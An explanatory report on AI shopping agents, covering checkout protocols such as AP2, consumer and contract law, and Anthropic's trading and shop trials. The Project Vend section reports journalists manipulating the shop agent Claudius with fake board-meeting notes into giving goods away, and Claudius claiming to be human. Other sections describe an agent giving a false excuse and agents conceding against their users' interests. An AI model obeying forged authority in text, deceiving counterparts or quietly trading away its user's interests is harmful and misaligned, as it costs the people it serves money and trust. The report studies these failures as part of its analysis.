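# When AI agents shop and sign contracts for people

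## How does an AI agent buy something for a person?

A shopping agent is an AI system that can choose goods or services and complete the purchase for a person (the user). The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the software searches, compares, fills in the order and pays, often without the user opening the shop's page. OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon have all offered some version of this, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Most consumer law developed around buyers who look at the page themselves.

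Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy headphones for at most $200. The agent finds a pair for $189, though the seller showed other buyers the same pair at $165. The agent keeps a $29 warranty that the seller preselected, starts a free trial that renews at $12 a month, and accepts terms with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The checkout total is $218, $18 over her limit. If Ana overlooks the trial, it will cost her another $144 a year.

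### From instruction to delivery

Ana's instruction sets the mandate, which is what the user authorised the agent to do, including limits on price, product and time. Her one-sentence instruction leaves a good deal open. For example, "at most $200" could refer to the headphones or to the whole bill. The product page lists the headphones at $189, but the checkout total is $218, so whether the agent has a reason to stop depends on which price it checks against the limit.

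Next, the agent turns Ana's sentence into search queries, opens shops or product feeds, and collects candidates. Its choice depends on which shops it can reach and how it weighs price against reviews, which Ana didn't specify. It has no obvious way to learn that the seller offers other people the same pair for $24 less.

At the checkout, the seller asks for agreement to its standard terms, which it writes itself and offers without negotiation. The agent clicks to accept, and the warranty and the trial go through with the same order. Payment follows within seconds. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, points out in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares, accepts terms and pays almost at once. Delivery is the only step still slow enough for a person to follow. Ana may first see what she bought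 when the confirmation email and the box arrive.

### Agents that use the seller's website

Many agents work through an ordinary browser, on pages the seller designed for people. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers, documentation and source code of several such systems and found a common cycle of observing, planning and acting.

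The agent observes the page by taking a screenshot, copying the page's code, or reading the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids. Some agents combine these methods. The software then plans by putting this material into a prompt with the user's goal and formatting instructions, and sending it to a large language model, which returns the next action. A browser-automation program carries out that action, such as clicking, scrolling, typing, or moving to another page. The page changes, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the goal has been reached.

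Some of Ana's trouble can start when the agent observes the page. Page code is long, so agents often compress it and keep only what looks important for the decision. If the compression drops the warranty line, the model cannot take the warranty into account. A pale grey "no thanks" link is also easy to miss in a screenshot, though it is plain text in the code. In the basic cycle, the $200 limit is just a phrase in the prompt. Unless the supplier has added a separate check, no part of the system other than the model adds up the total and compares it with the limit.

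Both of Ana's extras are plausible. Ersoy and colleagues built a test shop that can add a warranty to the cart automatically. They also describe a pop-up with a large blue button for a free trial and a small "x" to close it. The trial later charges the stored card.

### Agents that use a checkout protocol

An agent can also buy without using the seller's web page. Under a checkout protocol, the agent's software and the seller's software exchange structured data, such as product identifiers, quantities, prices, a delivery address and a total. The agent doesn't have to find buttons to click. A seller can still add a warranty to the order, but it is easier to spot because it appears as a line with a price.

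The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is one such standard. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payments company built it with OpenAI and Meta, and the latest version is dated 17 April 2026. An agent can use ACP to browse a catalogue, open, change and complete a checkout session, pass on a payment token, and receive shipping and refund updates. Lumar's *ACP*, a status page that the website-analysis vendor checked in November 2026, describes the protocol as still in early pilots and in decline since OpenAI closed the ChatGPT checkout that ran on it, though still in use as payment infrastructure.

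Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the narrower problem of how anyone other than the agent can know what the user agreed to. It is a security layer inside a commerce protocol, in particular the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the catalogue and the cart. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which adds support for purchases made when the user is absent. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, Mastercard has contributed a related technology called Verifiable Intent.

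AP2 turns the user's authorisation into signed digital records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate goes to the seller and covers what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how much may be paid, from which card and to whom. Each can be open, containing only conditions, or closed, referring to one finished order. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, allows two ways of using them.

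When the user is present, the agent fills a cart, the seller signs it, and the user sees the finished order on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. Her approval there, for instance with a fingerprint, produces the closed mandates. The trusted surface must run on conventional code with no language model, because the protocol's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker.

If the user will be absent during the purchase, she first signs open mandates that set her conditions for the order and the payment. The agent later assembles a cart and signs the closed mandates with its own key, which the open mandates identify. The seller must then check the order against her purchase conditions, and the firm that supplies the card credentials must check it against her payment conditions. Both checks run in fixed code. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the order, ties the payment to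 that exact cart, so a later change to the cart can be detected.

In this second route, the sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has the same limit as Ana's, 20,000 cents ($200), and includes a $199 pair of trainers. A $218 cart would exceed the limit, and the credential firm would have to return an error instead of a means of payment. The warranty could fail even if the total stayed under the limit, because AP2 lets the user list acceptable items and quantities, and an order with an extra item would not match that list.

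The rest of her purchase would probably pass. A $200 cap allows a price of $189 even if other people pay less. Version 0.2 defines conditions for sellers, items, amounts, cards, dates and repeat payments, but none for the wording of the seller's terms, so the arbitration clause would pass too. The item check would reject the trial if the seller listed it in the cart, but could miss it if it appeared in the terms. Developers can define further conditions, presumably including one for automatic renewals.

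The item check works on product identifiers, but Ana said only "headphones", so the agent has to turn that word into a list of models before she signs. Under AP2, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants and get her approval, and a seller that is unsure whether it can meet the request can ask her to come back and confirm. The signatures therefore prove what Ana approved on the screen, but they are weaker evidence of what she meant.

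### Agent tokens from the card networks

Protocols of this kind need the seller's cooperation. Card network programmes such as Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay require less from the seller. Linklaters, a law firm, describes them as combining substitute card details with verification of the agent and fraud controls.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, pays with a token. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID. The network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and charges the real card. Neither the agent nor the seller receives the real card's details. Because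 the token looks like a card, businesses can accept it with their existing systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but their sites and fraud checks must let the agent through.

A token protects the card number but does nothing about the warranty. The review screen, which showed $218, might have helped Ana if she read it before touching the sensor.

Card payments today don't routinely carry information about what the user told the agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body behind the card industry's shared specifications, has published a draft framework for agent payments that would give the participants in a card payment access to that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are also trying to make their separate protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant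 International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). For now, the checks that apply to a purchase depend on the agent, shop and card involved.

### Who has a contract with whom

Ana has a contract with the seller for the headphones if the law treats the agent's click as her own act (lawyers call this attribution). She may also have contracts with other companies if they provide the warranty and the trial.

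Ana has a separate contract with the agent supplier, the company that offers her the shopping agent. In it, the supplier may well disclaim responsibility for what she buys from others, which FPF describes as one way suppliers manage their risk. The supplier may not have developed the underlying model. For example, Ersoy and colleagues ran agents from several suppliers on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the model developer is a different company, it has a contract with the supplier but usually not with Ana.

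Ana has an agreement with the bank that issued her card, and the seller has one with its payment processor. The card network connects the bank and the processor.

The agent supplier and the seller may have no negotiated agreement. A browser agent can visit a shop whose owner has never heard of its supplier. A checkout protocol makes some arrangement more likely, but the sale can still be between the user and the shop. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT Wallet users, for example, deal directly with the business, which keeps control of pricing, returns and customer service. Under that model, Ana would complain to the seller about the $189 price and to the supplier about the agent's failure to untick the warranty, and each could blame the other. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among model providers, system providers and the businesses that deploy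 the result.

Under AP2, one company can also hold several of these roles, for example by supplying the agent, running the approval screen and providing the card credentials. It then takes on the duties of each role.

### How much the agent may do alone

The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy. A tool does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising reviews of headphones. An assistant plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out. An operator completes a defined task once the user authorises it, deals with routine problems and reports back. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting and asks for approval only when the stakes are high. For example, it might detect that Ana's old headphones have broken and start looking for a new pair. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves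 itself with little human help, though it may have a budget limit and a kill switch.

In March 2026 the regulators said most practical deployments were at the assistant and operator levels, and the top two levels were still largely theoretical. That month the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that early shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation.

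Ana's agent is an operator because she gave it one instruction and it did the rest. ChatGPT Wallet is closer to an assistant, at least at the moment of payment, because the user must approve each purchase. OpenAI chose that requirement, and it may not reflect what the model could do alone. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. AP2's mode for absent users already provides the technical means for this.

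### Four kinds of consumer protection

The laws that apply to a purchase like Ana's differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but most fall into four categories.

Duties to inform require the seller to tell the buyer certain facts before she commits, such as the full price, the main features of the product and the conditions of a subscription. These facts include the $29 for the warranty and the $12 monthly renewal.

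Laws against unfair conduct cover how businesses sell. Under UK law, as summarised by the Competition and Markets Authority, businesses must not mislead, manipulate or put undue pressure on consumers, whether through staff, algorithms or page design. US law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and an EU directive prohibits unfair commercial practices. A box that the seller has ticked in advance may break these rules.

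Under rules on unfair terms, a court may refuse to enforce a standard contract term that is too one-sided, even against a buyer who clicked "I agree". EU and UK law apply a general fairness test to consumer terms, while American courts rely largely on the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets them reject extremely lopsided bargains. These rules would be relevant to Ana's arbitration clause.

After a purchase, the buyer may have rights to cancel or get money back. Buyers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but the United States has no general federal equivalent. If goods are faulty, buyers have remedies against the seller. Payment law limits an account holder's losses from unauthorised payments, and card schemes let buyers dispute some other charges through their bank. For Ana, this could mean returning the headphones to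 the seller, cancelling the trial with whoever runs it, and asking her bank about the $18.

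## What have the first shopping agents shown in use?

Most shopping agents on sale today search on their own, then stop at payment and wait for the user. OpenAI tried offering a checkout inside its chatbot but later closed it. Figures on completed purchases and mistakes are scarce, so the most detailed results come from trials that Anthropic, another AI developer, ran among its own staff using real goods and small sums.

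### Launches and withdrawals

OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart took part, and *AI shopping agents*, an overview by the law firm CMS, describes Walmart customers browsing and buying in the chat. OpenAI has since closed the checkout. Its newer ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval before each payment.

At the supermarket chain Carrefour, the agent's part in the purchase ends a little earlier. Shoppers can fill a basket in ChatGPT, but they pay and arrange delivery on Carrefour's own site, according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, an article by two lawyers who advise businesses. The lawyers give several reasons for a retailer to handle that last step itself. A retailer that lets an agent finish the sale has less contact with the customer and less control over how its goods are presented. Some platforms also charge it a commission, and it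 may have to bear the cost when a customer disputes a payment. These reasons would explain Carrefour's arrangement, but they don't establish why OpenAI gave up its own.

Amazon's Buy for Me takes over more of the purchase. The customer finds another brand's product on Amazon and asks for it, and Amazon's software places the order on the brand's site, which the customer never visits. If Ana had bought her headphones this way, Amazon's software would have loaded the page with the preselected warranty, and she would not have seen it. The feature was available only to US customers when CMS wrote.

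Google lets people buy Walmart goods inside Gemini, its AI assistant. It also offers "agentic checkout", in which the user sets a target price for a product, the software tracks it, and the user confirms the order once the price falls to the target. Total Retail describes a more autonomous design, in which the agent follows an instruction such as "buy these sneakers if the price drops below $150" without asking again.

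Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop through the user's logged-in accounts. Amazon, the largest American shopping site, sued to keep Comet out and won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court has put the injunction on hold.

Suppliers have also restricted their agents in the UK. CMS reports that some agents could complete a purchase in the summer of 2025, but that guardrails later stopped them. The firm calls the legal position uncertain and untested, because UK rules assume that a person reviews the order just before placing it. This uncertainty may have made suppliers cautious.

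### Meta's Muse

Meta's Muse is the fullest example of an agent that shops alone and then checks with the user. It launched in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). The agent works on a separate virtual machine, or simulated computer, for each user, and Meta promised to keep the conversations away from its advertising. Muse launched in the UK on 24 November. Meta announced the EU launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026), with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

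GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that after an adult asks Muse to find a gift, the agent can keep comparing products, checking sizes and delivery times, and preparing an order while the app is closed. A standing request can stay open for days. At the checkout, the user must approve each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card.

A service outside the language model handles the card details. One option is Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which can issue a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. The user can check an activity log, watch the agent's browser session, take it over, or stop the task. Permissions for other accounts are separate, so she can let Muse read her email but not send any.

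Muse's approval step, like ChatGPT Wallet's review screen, would have given Ana a chance to remove the warranty. The virtual card might also have blocked the $12 renewals if the trial charged that card. But the approval step only helps if the user checks the order, and GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still have the right total.

Fourteen British retail and travel companies joined the launch, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Argos and easyJet, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). Some of them let customers connect their accounts so that Muse can look up a booking or repeat an order. For others, Muse navigates the public website, much like the browser agents that Ersoy and colleagues studied.

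Regulators are only starting to collect complaints. On the day of the UK launch, the CMA (2026) invited people to report their experiences with Muse and other agents through an online form it had set up with the other DRCF regulators. It also said Meta had changed its terms after the two held talks. The CMA advised users to check an agent's settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and suggested that some might want to start slowly. In joint tips, the CMA and the data protection regulator warn that mistakes can grow when an agent acts by itself.

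### Users, visits and forecasts

Muse grew quickly, passing 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November, two months after its launch, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*. But Muse also reads email and makes bookings, so its users may include people who have only asked it to sort school messages. The figure doesn't measure how many orders went through or how many people returned the goods.

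Traffic figures have the same weakness. Total Retail cites Adobe data showing that AI traffic to retail sites rose 4,700% in the year to mid-2025, and a report from the security firm HUMAN that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851% during 2025. Percentages that large usually mean the starting point was tiny. A visit also may not lead to a sale, and many of these agents come to copy prices and product descriptions.

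The large numbers in most articles about shopping agents are forecasts. Morgan Stanley projects that agents could drive 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030, and other analysts, cited by Deloitte, put the worldwide share as high as 25%. Morgan Stanley's range depends on how much people will choose to delegate, which nobody has measured yet. The closures and guardrails of the past year show that a product can also lose abilities after launch.

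### Project Deal: agents trading for staff

Anthropic's trials are much smaller than any of these products, but they record what the agents agreed to and at what price. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their own Claude agent.

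The agents then traded for a week in Slack, the company's chat program. They posted listings, negotiated and closed deals in ordinary language, without asking their users for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. In the market whose deals counted, the agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

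Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about the difference. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random and the same people offered the same things each time, it could estimate what the better model was worth.

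| What Anthropic measured | People with Opus compared with people with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
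| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even-handed | 4.05 against 4.06 |

A difference of two or three dollars matters when the median item cost $12 and the average was about $20. Two extra deals are also a lot, since the average participant in the real market took part in between five and six. Some individual price gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same stone for $35. Opus had started at $60 and let several interested buyers bid it up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and then lowered its price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

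Anthropic cautions that the price estimates cover only completed deals and that the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding promising partners, the estimates may overstate how well it haggled.

#### Did people notice?

Judging by the survey, participants mostly didn't notice a difference between the models. They saw their results from all four markets without knowing which was real, and rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

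With only 28 people, though, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for the better deals. Goods changed hands only in the market where everyone had Opus, so people judged Haiku's worse bargains from lists of hypothetical trades and never had to live with them.

A worse deal would be harder to notice outside the trial. The participants could compare all four sets of results, but someone who sells a bike for $38 through a single agent never learns that another agent would have got $65. Ana is in the same position with her $189 headphones, although the seller's pricing caused the gap in her case and the quality of her agent may have played no part.

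Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less. This is a problem for users who can easily change their instructions but can't afford a stronger model.

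#### What the agents got wrong

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he had. Anthropic took this partly as a sign of how well Claude had guessed his taste. It was also an ordinary shopping error that a single question would have prevented. The agent hadn't learned from the short interview what he already owned, and the rules of the trial left it no chance to ask.

Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and falsely blamed a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, but giving a seller false information, such as a made-up delivery address, could cause real trouble.

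#### Why staff are a poor stand-in for shoppers

The volunteers worked for an AI company and liked the idea enough to sign up. Anthropic jokes about their "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI into their lives. They were also spending money the company had given them, which makes a bad purchase easier to accept. So the 46% who said they would pay for such a service are weak evidence of the general public's willingness to pay.

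The sellers were also unusual, because they were colleagues selling their own belongings. Someone who sold a coworker a bad bike would see the buyer again at work. None of the sellers had a sales department, a page design tested on thousands of visitors, or a subscription that renews. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents to face different incentives when they deal with companies. The trial can't show how often an agent would keep an unwanted warranty, or whether an older or less confident user could get their money back.

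The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the volunteers being typical. The model that negotiated better for Anthropic's staff would probably do better for other people too, though the size of the gap could be quite different. The gap matters less when an agent buys at a fixed price, as Ana's did.

### The book trade

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books on their behalf, looking for one each person would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well each agent judged its user's taste.

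The agent put any two of those books in the same order as the user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten books make 45 pairs, so it got about 27 right instead of 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is limited knowledge of a person's taste to base purchases on.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The duplicate snowboard is consistent with this. Ana's one-line request also gives her agent too little information about her, and a better negotiator wouldn't fix that.

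The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. This time, though, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). The many repeats may have revealed an effect too small to show in the earlier trial.

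Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their own users had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. Most people would probably approve of this among colleagues swapping paperbacks. Such concessions are harder to accept when a user wants her agent to get a good price from a company, because she would pay for them and might never find out.

Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair result. It is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. It has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the task and the rules, similar to AP2's mandates for payments.

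### Shops run by an AI

In Project Vend, Anthropic used Claude as a seller rather than a buyer. The shop was a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was called Claudius. It could search the web for products and write to wholesalers. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, played the wholesaler and sent people to restock the shop.

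Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop at Anthropic, lost money. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded from this first phase that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business.

A second shop, in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, did worse. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Nearly 70 journalists took turns talking to Claudius on Slack, and twice they got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they used fake notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of Claudius's supervisor, another AI. Claudius also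 approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away. By the end, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

These customers were trying to break the shop, and they had plenty of time and nothing to lose. Ordinary buyers would do less damage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is also an old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. So we can't use the losses to estimate how often a shopping agent would be cheated in normal use.

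The way Claudius was deceived is more worrying than the amount of money involved. Claudius had no reliable way to tell a real board decision from a fake one, because both reached it as text. A shopping agent has the same difficulty, because the seller writes most of what the agent reads during a purchase. A seller also has more to gain than a journalist, and can try the same wording on thousands of agents until it finds one that works.

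The journalists talked Claudius out of obeying the second AI, so it didn't save the newsroom shop. A minimum price set in ordinary code would have applied whatever anyone wrote in the chat. AP2's fixed check on the user's spending limit works the same way, so it would apply even if a seller had convinced Ana's agent that the warranty was compulsory. Muse's approval step has a person do the check instead.

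## Is a contract made by an AI agent binding?

A contract made by an AI agent is usually binding. When Ana's agent orders headphones and the seller accepts, Ana has bought them, even though she never saw the page. American legislatures settled this around 2000, and English and European law reach much the same result through different legal rules. The harder case is an agent that exceeds its instructions, as Ana's did when it spent $218 despite a $200 limit.

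### The American statutes

According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". This definition appears to cover a shopping agent that buys without asking first.

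Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* repeats this rule word for word. The section also covers a person who deals with a program, as online shoppers do. If Ana had approved the order on a review screen, she would have made the contract herself by dealing with the seller's software.

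A contract normally requires an intention to make one. In their official comment on section 14, the drafters wrote that this intention comes from programming and using the machine. That reasoning worked well for a company that had set up its own ordering system. But Ana did not program the agent, and the company that did may want something different. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that steers purchases towards a partner shop with worse offers.

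Section 14 also leaves open whom the contract binds. Section 9 covers this question of attribution. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which can be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, because the agent is her tool. One of the comment's examples is a computer programmed by its owner to order stock within particular parameters. The comment has no example of an agent going outside a parameter, as Ana's did.

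Both sides can cite the drafters' preface. It states that the actions of machines will bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction, but also that attribution is left to law outside UETA. The two passages are consistent if UETA removes only the objection that no human reviewed the contract and leaves any other objections available.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010), bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a court has to look elsewhere, probably to section 9 and the ordinary law on agents. Ana's agent still counts as an electronic agent under E-SIGN even though she gave it the original instruction, because the U.S. Code's definition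 depends on whether an individual reviewed the action when it happened.

New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, which doesn't mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that courts there could fill the gap with E-SIGN.

### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models do. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier rules were written on the assumption that the parties programmed or ran their own systems. The new law allows for people like Ana, who use a system that a company runs and that they have little control over.

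Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act a system's action is, that procedure applies. A marketplace's rules could, for instance, treat every order from an account as the account holder's. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. Ana is the obvious candidate, although her supplier controls most of the settings. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

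Article 8, which is optional for states, deals with unexpected results separately. The seller may not rely on an action by Ana's agent if two things are true:

- Ana could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

Ana would struggle with both. Shopping agents make mistakes, and the more clearly her supplier warned her about them, the harder it is to call an extra warranty unforeseeable. A seller that receives an ordinary order through its website has no way to know about her $200 limit. The article would help her more if the agent ordered 200 pairs of headphones, because the seller should then suspect a mistake.

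The Model Law has no force until a state enacts it, and none appears to have done so yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) table of states that have enacted its texts, dated 1 September 2026, stops at a model law from 2022 and has no column for this one. But more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, including the Model Law.

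### What did the program's user know?

UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for determining what a person knew or intended when a program acted for her, but dropped it and left the matter to judges. Singapore's highest court had already dealt with this question for a simpler kind of program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had given the algorithm a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the usual supply of orders. Other customers' accounts then automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

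A majority of the court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by doing so. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But both sides had traded through programs, and no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not set the price to exploit someone else's error. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that the price was absurd.

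The trades were enforceable even though no person had reviewed them, which weakens the case of a user who wants to escape a contract on that ground alone. The majority's test for knowledge is harder to apply to a shopping agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it did exactly what one identifiable person had programmed it to do. Ana, by contrast, wrote a single sentence, her supplier wrote the agent's instructions, and a third company may have trained the model. None of them decided that the agent should keep the warranty. The court didn't need to decide whose knowledge counts in such a case.

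### England and the EU

English courts have long enforced contracts that a machine made for its owner. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver made a contract with a car park by driving up to an automatic ticket machine. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate contracts that rely on computer code. None of this directly settles what happens when a consumer's own software exceeds a limit.

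EU law leaves the basic rules on forming a contract to the member states. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires them to let people conclude contracts electronically, but has no rule for deciding whose act it is when a program places an order. German courts attribute an automated declaration to the person or company using the computer. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that differences between national laws hinder trade that relies on AI, and that earlier UN texts don't adequately address AI's autonomy.

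### Tool, agent or person?

Legal scholars have three main ways of explaining why a program's deal should bind its user.

The simplest approach is to treat the program as a tool of the person using it. UETA's comment, UNCITRAL's guide and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, all do this. Under this approach, Ana is as responsible for her agent's order as for one she types herself. Sellers benefit because they don't have to investigate who or what is placing an order. But the user takes the risk of every odd purchase, including ones that no sensible person in her position would have made.

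Samir Chopra and Laurence White object to that result in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would apply the rules for human agents, so that a program's deal binds the user when it falls within the authority the user gave or appeared to give. The user would have a defence if the program exceeded its authority and the seller had reason to know. Anthony Bellia had already looked to agency law for guidance in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001). Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* takes a similar position on "black box" programs, whose choices people can't predict or explain. Scholz would have courts treat them as constructive agents, which the law would count as agents for this purpose although they never agreed to be.

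A seller can sue a human agent who falsely claims authority, but an AI shopping agent has no money and no legal existence, so the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or the agent supplier.

Making the program a legal person would in theory fill that gap. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison considered this in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996). UETA's drafters quoted their article when they allowed that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and wrote that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Linarelli's *Artificial general intelligence and contract* (2019) discusses the objection that contract law presupposes a party already recognised as a legal person. Linarelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation* (2023) lists what an AI would need before it could contract for itself, including the ability to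 understand and accept a binding commitment.

Treating Ana's agent as a legal person would do little for her or the seller. The agent would own the headphones and owe $218, which it couldn't pay unless someone gave it assets or insurance. UNCITRAL rejects legal personhood for automated systems so firmly that its drafters avoided describing them as "autonomous" or as making "decisions".

For an ordinary purchase, Ana is bound whether the program counts as a tool or an agent. The distinction starts to matter when the program exceeds its limits.

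### Can two language models agree to anything?

A more basic objection is that messages between programs may not amount to an agreement at all. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, uses such exchanges to attack the objective theory, which American law schools have taught for a century. Under this theory, courts judge whether people have agreed by their outward words and conduct, whatever they privately thought. In the classic case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had been drinking signed a contract to sell his farm and could not escape the sale by claiming that he had been bluffing.

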